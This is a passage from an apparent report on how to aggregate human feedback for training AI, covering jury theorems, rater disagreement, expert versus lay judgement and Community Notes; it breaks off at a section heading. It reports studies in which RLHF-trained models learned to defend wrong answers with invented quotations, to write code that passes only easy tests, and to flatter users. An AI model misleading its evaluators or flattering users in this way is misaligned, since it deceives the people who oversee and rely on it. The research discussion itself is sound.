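Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" method in 2017 for questions that most people get wrong. Everyone gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer, and the method selects the answer that turns out more popular than predicted. Suppose a group is asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say "yes", but the group predicts on average that 75% will. "No" gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%, so the method selects "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know that tend to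 realise that many others do not, while those who answer "yes" expect most people to agree with them. The method needs a minority that knows the answer and also knows that most others don't, and on an obscure drug interaction there may be no such minority among the raters.

### When no independent answer exists

All these methods for finding the truth assume that there is a right answer that doesn't depend on what the raters say. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this "the main metaphysical assumption" of jury theorems. If a panel's vote itself determines which jokes are acceptable, the majority is right by definition, and a larger panel cannot be more accurate than a smaller one.

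Suppose 60% of a community find the wedding joke offensive. The majority of a random panel of nine will find it offensive 73% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. The same percentages apply to panels getting a factual question right when each rater is right 60% of the time. A larger panel removes factual mistakes more reliably, but its majority verdict on the joke more reliably leaves out the 40% who did not mind it.

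The more sophisticated methods can mislead here too. Dawid and Skene's method would treat people who often dissent as poor raters. The surprisingly popular method would label the joke offensive if more people objected than the panel expected, although this would show only that the panel had misjudged how many people would object.

Some questions of value may have independent answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that jury theorems could apply to moral facts, including those a society has constructed, as long as the facts exist before the vote. But a developer would need reason to think that raters usually recognise these facts, and there is no agreed answer key to test the raters against. If raters are wrong more often than right, a larger panel will be more likely to reach the wrong answer.

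The wording of the question also matters. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that asking British voters whether they prefer to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, while asking whether membership is better for the country seems to ask for a judgement that could be correct or incorrect. For the grandmother's tea, a developer can average estimates of how often it harms children, giving more weight to better-informed ones, but has no similar test of accuracy for deciding whose view of acceptable risk should count for more.

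### Keeping disagreement in the training data

Developers can respect differences in values by training on every rating. In the reward model described earlier, if 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, keeping all their ratings should put A's score ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points above B's. If the developer first replaces the ratings with the majority's choice, every comparison favours A, and its lead can grow much larger.

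The final stage of training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so keeping the ratings is not enough to preserve a split in opinion. Under the standard formula, the odds between two answers that began equally likely become e^(lead/β), where the lead is the difference in their scores and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With β = 0.1, if 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the trained model favours A by about 58 to 1. A developer who wants the model to reflect the split has to design the final stage to preserve it as well.

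Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined what happens to disagreement in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. They disagreed about 48.7% of the posts used for training. In the test set, they disagreed about 950 posts, and for 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

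Careless reading does not seem to explain most of these splits. The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their choice. In 58.2% of pairs who chose different labels for these posts, at least half of the words that either person highlighted were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. But with only three workers per post, Muhumuza and colleagues could not separate cultural differences from personal ones, or rule out that some of the dissenters had misread a post.

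They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model that can sort text into categories. The first learned from the majority label, and the second from the share of workers who chose each label. The third learned to predict the labels of 106 individual workers and averaged the predictions.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence in wrong answers about hateful/offensive splits |
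|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Share choosing each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Individual workers, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage, and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures give only limited support for this, because accuracy here means matching a single label, presumably the majority's, and a model that gave the minority view would be scored as wrong. The confidence figures are more informative. The model trained on majority labels was much surer of its wrong answers about the posts that had divided people, so a moderator using it would have little warning that these posts were contested.

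Developers can also choose whose views should count, as in jury learning. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's judgement, so its user can decide afterwards how much weight each demographic group gets. For a post insulting a religious minority, a moderator could give members of that minority half the seats on the simulated jury. The method makes this choice explicit, but the moderator still has to justify it. Muhumuza and colleagues could not test jury learning because HateXplain lacks the information it requires about annotators' backgrounds.

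Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how different ways of handling disagreement among raters affect chatbot-style models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, and raters differed in 85.3% of cases. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did.

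The researchers trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in different ways, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results. Compared with models without this training, toxicity scores fell by 0.242 when the researchers kept every rating, 0.229 when they averaged the ratings for each answer, 0.158 when they used a majority vote, and 0.146 when they chose one rating at random. Scores fell by just 0.039 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed, perhaps partly because this left much less training data.

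Ali and colleagues attribute the gain of about 53% over majority voting to preserving disagreement, but averaging did about as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number. A likelier explanation is that one person's strong objection can shift an average even when the majority outvotes it. How the ratings were combined also mattered more than the raters' gender. Keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote made a difference of 0.084 in toxicity scores, while training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered the scores by 0.035.

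These results are a good reason to avoid majority votes when training a model to be less toxic. They do not show which method represents the raters most fairly, because GPT-4o-mini applied one standard of toxicity to every model, and the raters had disagreed about what counts as toxic.

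## The case for letting experts decide factual questions

The maximum daily dose on a packet of paracetamol stays the same however many raters misremember it. The case for experts begins with questions of this kind:

1. Some questions have a right answer that does not depend on what anyone thinks.
2. Some people get these questions right much more often than others.
3. A developer can find out, at least roughly, who those people are.
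4. The purpose of feedback on such a question is to move the model towards the right answer.

It follows that developers should take feedback on factual questions from the people most likely to be right, or at least give their ratings more weight. The argument doesn't require experts to be infallible, and it doesn't give a pharmacist's opinion of the wedding joke any extra weight. Few people would dispute the first and last steps of the argument for a drug dose. The second and third are harder to establish, and this has to be done separately for each subject.

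The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, sets a fairly demanding standard for the second step. An expert has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than the vast majority of people, and can use that knowledge to answer new questions. She must also know a substantial body of truths, so if nearly everyone is badly wrong about a subject, someone who only avoids a few common mistakes is not an expert. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from being widely believed to be one, and a developer who recruits by job title is relying on reputation as a sign of expertise.

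### How a layperson can choose between experts

Suppose a developer hires two pharmacists, and they disagree about whether the grandmother's tea interacts with a common cough medicine. The developer's staff know no pharmacology, but Goldman lists five kinds of evidence they could use to decide which pharmacist to believe.

A layperson listening to two pharmacists argue won't be able to judge most of the premises, but may notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman counts this as an indirect sign of expertise. He gives less weight to speed and fluency, since a well-coached witness can have both.

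They can also ask what other experts think. Each further opinion counts only to the extent that the person would have been less likely to hold it if it were false. In terms of odds, once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second endorsement changes the odds that the claim is true by a factor of

P(second expert agrees, if the claim is true) / P(second expert agrees, if the claim is false),

where both probabilities take the first expert's endorsement as given. If the second pharmacist would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, her agreement triples the odds. If she repeats whatever her old professor says, both probabilities are 100% and her agreement adds nothing. This is why Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

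Credentials are a third kind of evidence, though they rest on the agreement of the experts who award them. The fourth is evidence of the experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies with non-profit sponsors, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A layperson today cannot check a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on that day can. Someone whose predictions keep coming true evidently knows something other people do not. She can then train other experts and vouch for them, so a few checked records support trust in many people.

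Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that these are the right tests but doubts that novices can use them when they most need to. A practised debater working for an industry will often out-argue a genuine scientist. Consensus is easy to look up, but people who reject climate science reply that it is groupthink, and a novice cannot easily tell whether they are right. Scientists properly rely on one another, and judging when they do so too much takes knowledge of their field. Levy concludes that people use the tests to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works badly unless they started with good sources.

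A developer is better placed than Levy's novice to identify experts because it has the money and time to test every candidate on the same questions, using ones whose answers have since become clear. There are plenty of such questions about drug doses and interactions. But someone has to choose the reference work or medical regulator that supplies the answers, and that choice depends on the kind of trust Levy describes. Where outcomes take decades to appear, or nobody records them, the developer has little more evidence than a novice does.

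### What ordinary approval rewards

Advocates of expert feedback also point to evidence that other raters can be swayed by qualities other than accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) analysed existing preference data and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that when models were prompted to write more assertively, raters noticed fewer of the factual errors in their answers. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani et al., 2025) cites experiments by Wu and Aji in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

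These findings concern raters' judgements of particular answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model trains on such judgements, using two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, words and parts of words) and a question with two possible answers, then picked one and argued for it. Several readers without a time limit had already established which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote code, which counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, 34 on average.

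For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one model on human ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests. Pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The reward matched human judgments about as well as the evaluators' judgments matched one another.

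The researchers then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers from before and after the training. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs, which they could run, and had ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned more money. Each task used 250 questions.

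| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | up 18.3 points |

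Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options. The trained models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked quotations, and to write code that was harder to read but passed the tests an evaluator was likely to try.

Wen and colleagues used small models that are now several generations old, and three minutes is not long for a passage of that length. The result also only partly supports relying on experts. The programming evaluators knew their subject, but the training misled them too, so expertise gave limited protection without time to check an answer. A larger or more varied pool of evaluators might not have done much better with the same three minutes.

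Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main model, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In its account of 2 May, the company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

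Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But the incident is consistent with the experiments, and in this case a few experienced testers noticed a problem that had not shown up in the trial with ordinary users. Later in 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al.) reported that people discussing personal conflicts rated flattering answers as better and trusted them more. The study covered advice rather than facts, but a developer who collects approval ratings gets the same kind of signal for both.

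### Replacing approval with checks and criteria

Developers already use automatic checks for mathematics and code. These checks keep raters' preference for confident prose from affecting the score, but they have to cover what matters. Wen and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward for programming, and the model learned to pass two easy tests without getting better at the task.

When no program can check an answer, developers can ask experts to write the rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, is the best-known example. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets divided by the highest possible total.

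Suppose a physician wrote three criteria for grading answers to "How much paracetamol can I safely take?": 7 points for stating the correct daily maximum, 5 for asking whether the user takes other medicines that contain paracetamol, and −8 for recommending more than the maximum. A reply that only states the maximum would score 7 of the 12 possible points, or 58%. A friendly reply that asks about other medicines but recommends too much would score −3 points (5 − 8), or −25%. Its friendliness would add no points because the physician didn't write a criterion for it.

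The method makes good use of scarce experts, because a physician writes the criteria once and a model can apply them to any number of replies. *ProfBench*, which the chip company Nvidia published later in 2025, extended the approach to physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. But scoring in HealthBench also involves a value judgment. How many points a reply should lose for a dangerous recommendation, compared with failing to ask a needed question, depends partly on how cautious a chatbot should be, and physicians have no special authority on that.

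### When experts disagree

Expert feedback is most useful when different experts would give roughly the same answer. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested for such agreement in mental health. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rating scales and practising together, then rated 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The replies came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy, severity of potential harm, and clarity about the limits of an AI.

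Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies rather than between raters. Researchers commonly treat anything below 0.40 as poor. The correlations for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Even when all three psychiatrists' scores were averaged, the highest correlation was only 0.556.

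The lowest figure was for clarity about an AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and explained in an interview that a reply deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. More training on the scale would not have settled this, because the two disagreed about what an AI owes its users, which is a question of value.

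The correctness ratings are a bigger problem for the case for experts. Raters judged whether a reply conformed to clinical evidence, which is about as close to a factual question as the study came, and their agreement was still only 0.204. The low agreement may be partly statistical. If most replies are about equally correct, their correctness varies little, and small differences between raters dominate the result. Jafari and colleagues also had just three raters, all trained in the United States, and call their result an existence proof that other panels need to replicate.

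Jafari and colleagues attribute the psychiatrists' disagreement to three coherent outlooks. One psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, one cared most about whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, and one stressed cultural context. The interviews support this, but some of the numbers are hard to interpret. Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every scale, but later interpret the third psychiatrist's high harm scores to mean that the replies were more dangerous. They also say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, although in their figures replies that might reinforce hallucinations produced slightly more (an average deviation of 0.602 points, against 0.598 for suicidal thoughts). Replies about ADHD produced the least, at 0.461.

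Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show whether they would have given the same ratings a second time. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on this from another field. Nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. About three months later, they rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell and 37.5% rose by a point. The paper does not include the number of scores compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight, so they show only that experts' scores can drift.

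In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores, using one method of model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a trained model. Averaged over the experts, the edited model matched the exact score 36% of the time for technical validity but only 4% of the time for innovativeness. Telling the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their professional background made it less accurate for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. Perhaps the experts could not fully describe how they judged, or had changed their minds by the time they filled in the questionnaire. Either explanation would be a reason for caution about relying on expert-written criteria. However, the study measures how well a model imitates experts, and does not show how far they agreed with one another or whether they were right.

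Business proposals are also a hard case for expertise by Goldman's standards. Whether a product will find a market is a factual question, but nobody had checked these experts' earlier predictions against what happened. Pharmacists' knowledge of doses has been checked this way many times. In psychiatry the record is mixed, and one psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said there is "no blood test for a good response". Experience alone does not make up for missing checks. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are subject to much the same cognitive biases as novices. The second step of the argument therefore holds for doses, but a developer cannot assume that it holds for every question in a professional's field.

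### Approval is not criticism

Supporters of diverse feedback can accept nearly all of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. The evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues worked alone, against the clock, and reported only how confident they were that an answer was correct. The ChatGPT users who clicked a thumbs-up did not have to give a reason or hear anyone else's. González Barman and colleagues propose discussions in which raters could also explain in writing what is wrong with an answer. If one evaluator in the experiment had found that a quotation was invented and been able to show the others the passage, most of them would probably have changed their verdict.

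Experts may need such criticism too. Goldman himself warns that a whole discipline can share a bias, and he mentions feminist philosophers' argument that a field which excludes certain standpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or see its significance. The agreement of other experts, and the credentials they award, would then be misleading in the same direction. González Barman and colleagues give the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when social scientists and retirement home managers helped expose problematic assumptions in epidemiologists' models.

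This reply shows that the experiments on approval are not evidence against organised criticism, but they are not evidence for it either, because none of them tested it. Wider participation also has a drawback. Jafari and colleagues expect that adding patients, carers and community health workers to the psychiatrists would increase disagreement. Somebody still has to decide whether an objection is sound. If a layperson objects to an answer about a dose, the best judge will usually be a pharmacist, who would have to answer the objection with evidence instead of outvoting the layperson.

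## How diverse lay panels perform on factual claims

Research on misinformation comes closer to testing a diverse panel than the experiments on approval ratings do. Social media carries far more doubtful stories than professional fact-checkers can review, so researchers have asked whether groups of ordinary people with opposing politics could judge those stories instead.

### Two experiments on news stories

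In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles selected by Facebook's systems, which favoured stories that looked misleading or were spreading widely. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening, which took about 36 seconds per article. Half the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online.

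The three fact-checkers all put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time. Their accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect, and Allen and colleagues used this figure as the benchmark for laypeople. When laypeople could see the publisher, the average rating of eight of them, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which is not significantly lower than the benchmark. With 22 laypeople the correlation was 0.66, which is significantly higher. When they couldn't see the publisher, it took 12 laypeople to match the fact-checkers.

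This comparison flatters the crowd a little, because the average of three fact-checkers is a steadier target than any one of them. If a fourth professional had agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another, her correlation with their average would have been about

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) = 0.72.

By that standard, 22 laypeople nearly matched one professional, which is a good result for people who had read a few lines and done no research. They did worse on articles the fact-checkers disagreed about. Given one true article and one that was not true, a group of 26 rated the true one higher at least 90% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but less than 80% of the time when they had not.

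Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a group of 26 Democrats did not do significantly better than a politically balanced group of the same size. Choosing only people with high political knowledge made no significant difference at that size either, although it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the professionals. Balancing the group politically therefore sacrificed little accuracy, and it protects a platform from the charge that its raters all lean one way, though that is a smaller benefit than making the crowd more accurate.

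*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reached a less hopeful conclusion. The researchers regularly picked the most popular new article from each of three groups of low-quality news sites, which leaned left, leaned right or had no clear slant. About 90 Americans and several professional fact-checkers judged each of the 135 articles within 72 hours of publication. In *A Modest Ox*, team members Sanderson and Tucker (2021) report that a single professional agreed with the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. Groups of laypeople agreed with the professionals' most common verdict less than 63% of the time, whether the researchers picked them at random or balanced them by ideology. Groups with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods, using the crowd's answers as input, reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional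 on the same articles.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the difference. All their articles came from sites known for false stories, while Facebook's set included mainstream outlets. In their unpublished research, people judged mainstream articles more accurately. Their participants also read whole articles instead of headlines. Finally, they judged new stories, often before any journalist had checked them, whereas many of the Facebook articles were months or years old. If timing explains much of the gap, the laypeople who judged the Facebook articles were partly repeating what reporters had already established. A chatbot's raters would then do better on a long-settled question about paracetamol than on a drug interaction that researchers reported last week.

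Both teams measured agreement with professionals, which is an imperfect substitute for truth, more so on some questions than others. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared verdicts by *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact on statements by Donald Trump. The two outlets almost always agreed on whether a statement was true, but only moderately on how deceptive it was.

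### How Community Notes decides what to show

The researchers chose what each person would judge in both experiments, but volunteers choose for themselves in Community Notes, the scheme for correcting posts on X (formerly Twitter). It began in January 2021 as Birdwatch. According to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, volunteers need a verified phone number, six months on X and a clean record. They start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' final outcomes. An algorithm, whose code and data are public, then selects which notes everyone sees.

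An early version showed notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, which a like-minded crowd could easily achieve. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, who worked at Twitter, replaced it with a model that separates a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. The model predicts user *u*'s rating of note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful, as

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + (*f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ).

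Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is how lenient the user is, and *i*ₙ is the note's general helpfulness. The last term measures how well the user's viewpoint, *f*ᵤ, fits the note's, *f*ₙ. The model has no data on anyone's politics and infers the viewpoints from which users rated which notes as helpful. In practice, negative numbers correspond to the left and positive ones to the right.

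In the 2022 version, a note appeared publicly if *i*ₙ was at least 0.40 and was labelled not helpful if *i*ₙ was −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings.

The model chooses the numbers that best predict the ratings, but it pays a penalty for large ones: 0.15 times the square of each *i* and only 0.03 times the square of each *f*. It therefore explains ratings by viewpoint wherever it can. Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (*i*ᵤ = 0), and that left-wing raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-wing raters +1. With these values fixed, three notes with 20 ratings each would score as follows:

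| Ratings | General helpfulness (*i*ₙ) | Shown? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 left and 10 right, all helpful | 0.69 | Yes |
| 20 left, all helpful | 0.12 | No |
| 10 left helpful, 10 right not helpful | 0.20 | No |

The first two notes have the same number of helpful ratings and no unhelpful ones. Only the first is shown, because the model can attribute the second note's popularity to its viewpoint.

Wojcik and colleagues also removed raters whose early ratings matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. This test and a similar one for people who had written notes removed about half of all ratings. The tests keep out careless and hostile raters, but, like Dawid and Skene's method, they can also silence someone who is right when most people are wrong.

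The measure of diversity here is also narrow. Each rater has a single viewpoint number, because adding a second improved the predictions very little. A rater's nationality, class or experience of illness matters only if it affects her position on that scale.

### How accurate the notes are

In a survey of 15,935 Twitter users in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post. In an earlier survey, Republicans found notes chosen by the new model about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about three points more helpful. When Twitter showed notes to a random selection of its users, those users liked or shared the posts 25–34% less often than other users.

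These results show that the notes persuade people on both sides of politics, but not that the notes are true. Wojcik and colleagues counted a note as informative if it made readers less likely to believe the post, so a convincing but mistaken note would also have counted.

The best-known direct check of accuracy covers Community Notes about COVID-19 and vaccines. Matthew Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined were entirely accurate, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Notes. This is strong evidence that volunteers can get medical facts right. It is weaker evidence that the voting rule works, since the notes may have been accurate because their writers used good sources on a well-documented subject. The figure also leaves out every false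 post that received no note.

Some of those sources are professional fact-checkers. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that one note in twenty explicitly refers to a fact-checking source, and that the share is higher on sensitive topics. Volunteers also rely on experts whenever they link to a health agency or a scientific paper. Meta has replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with community notes. If other companies do the same and fact-checkers lose their funding, volunteers will have fewer professional checks to cite.

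### Late notes and missing notes

A note can't appear until people who usually disagree have rated it. In one study that Mohammadi and colleagues review, notes took 15 hours on average to appear, by which time a post had typically reached 80% of its audience. Another study found an average of about 24 hours, and that 99.3% of misleading posts had received a debunking reply within two hours. A May 2026 study of 237,180 posts with notes and their reposts, quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), found that notes reduce the spread of posts but often appear after the most viral stage.

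Most proposed notes never appear. On 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, none reached helpful status. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Other researchers found that accurate notes on more polarising subjects were less likely to appear.

This follows from the scoring rule. If one party's supporters reject a true statement about an election, a note making that statement will score like the third one in the table, however good its evidence. Wojcik and colleagues set a high threshold because they thought showing a bad note would do more damage than missing a good one. That is defensible for a volunteer scheme, but it means readers can infer very little from the absence of a note about whether a post is true.

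People can also exploit the rule. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note correcting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note reached helpful status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later it lost that status. The timing does not prove that the campaign caused the change, but in simulations that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, a small share of biased raters could keep helpful notes from appearing.

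### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decided which ones to show. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one such system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web, checked whether there was enough evidence for a correction, and published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

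A smaller share of the AI notes reached helpful status, 13.07% compared with 18.02% of human notes. But X released posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so the AI notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings. For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18.

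Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes do better with raters across the political spectrum, but in their model the advantage, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.10 for neutral and left-leaning raters and only about 0.01 for right-leaning ones. AI notes had a clear advantage on health and medicine, where good sources are easy to find, and little or none on AI-generated images and similar content.

Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 their AI system, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown on X while using only 22% of raters' effort. It was the first to propose a note on 60% of the posts where it competed with other writers. On 42% of posts with a helpful note, all the helpful notes came from AI, so the system seems to have added corrections that nobody else would have supplied.

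But relying on one main writer weakens a safeguard that crowds normally provide, which is that different people make different mistakes. One system may repeat the same mistake in thousands of notes. The Community Writer drafts its notes with versions of Grok, the chatbot from the company that runs X. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* points out that Grok has given false information about the Holocaust and a terrorist attack in France. Human raters can reject such errors only if they notice them.

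Raters can also reject accurate notes. The misinformation researcher Renée DiResta built an AI bot to write fact-checking notes for the 2026 US midterm elections. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, on her newsletter Agents of Influence, she reports that accuracy and neutral wording do not guarantee that raters will publish a correction.

### Training models on community ratings

The ratings can also serve as training data. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes "reinforcement learning from community feedback", which works like RLHF except that the reward comes from people with differing views. If the reward follows the scoring rule above, a model gains little by pleasing only the largest group of raters, because one side's approval adds little to a note's score.

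One version of this idea, Supernotes, chooses among drafts without retraining the model that writes them. A language model reads the notes people have proposed for a post and writes several new ones. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicts how a simulated jury of diverse raters would judge each draft, and the system picks the highest-scoring one. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), the preprint of the review by Mohammadi and colleagues, reports that people rated the results significantly more helpful than the best human notes.

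The Community Writer uses two writing models: a standard version of Grok and CN Grok, which has had extra training on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgement and presentation. Each model can draft up to three notes, and a classifier trained on past ratings picks the best of each model's drafts. Other filters then remove notes that seem unlikely to succeed, and after publication the system deletes those that raters are turning against. When drafts from both models pass the filters, the system always submits CN Grok's and only sometimes the other. The Community Writer's 52% share of published notes is the result of this whole process, so we can't determine from it how much the extra training contributed.

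*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name, reinforcement learning from community feedback, for training on citations. Citations show what a research community pays attention to, but a paper can collect many from people who all think alike. This version therefore lacks the protection against like-minded agreement that makes community ratings attractive.

In the note-writing systems, a note succeeds if it is rated helpful, but the models trained by Wen and colleagues won approval for wrong answers too, partly by inventing quotations. Requiring support from both left and right would discourage a model from flattering either side, but it would do much less to prevent invented quotations that neither side checks.

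### What agreement between opponents measures

Agreement between people who usually disagree is a good filter for partisan errors, because one side will usually object to a mistake that appeals to the other, but it cannot filter errors that both sides share. If left-wing and right-wing raters all believed that antibiotics cure colds, a note saying so could score 0.69, and a correct note could fall below −0.08. Shared errors also limit the jury theorem.

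The rule can also withhold a true note because one side dislikes it. This is tolerable for Community Notes, since a post can go without a note, but a chatbot has no such neutral option when someone asks who won the 2020 election. If developers used the same threshold for facts, their models would be least informative on the subjects where people most need a reliable answer.

Cross-group ratings are better suited to judging whether a correct answer sounds partisan or will persuade people who distrust its source. Whether the answer is correct has to be judged on evidence, and people with different views can help with that by doing more than voting. The preprint of the review by Mohammadi and colleagues describes an experiment in which pairs of people wrote more helpful notes than individuals did, and politically mixed pairs did better than others on Republican-leaning posts. In another experiment,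 with over 800 participants, people who received counterarguments from a language model were more likely to write good notes. In both experiments, the disagreement came while the note could still be changed.

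## Interactive objectivity: how criticism from differing standpoints corrects factual claims

Someone who disagrees with a draft note can explain what is wrong with it, and the writer can then correct it. Helen Longino, an American philosopher of science, has argued since 1990 that exchanges like this make scientific claims objective, and that the claims become more objective as they survive criticism from people with differing standpoints. If she is right, diverse annotators could improve a chatbot's answers on facts as well as values, but they would have to explain their objections as well as rate the answers.

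### Why evidence depends on assumptions

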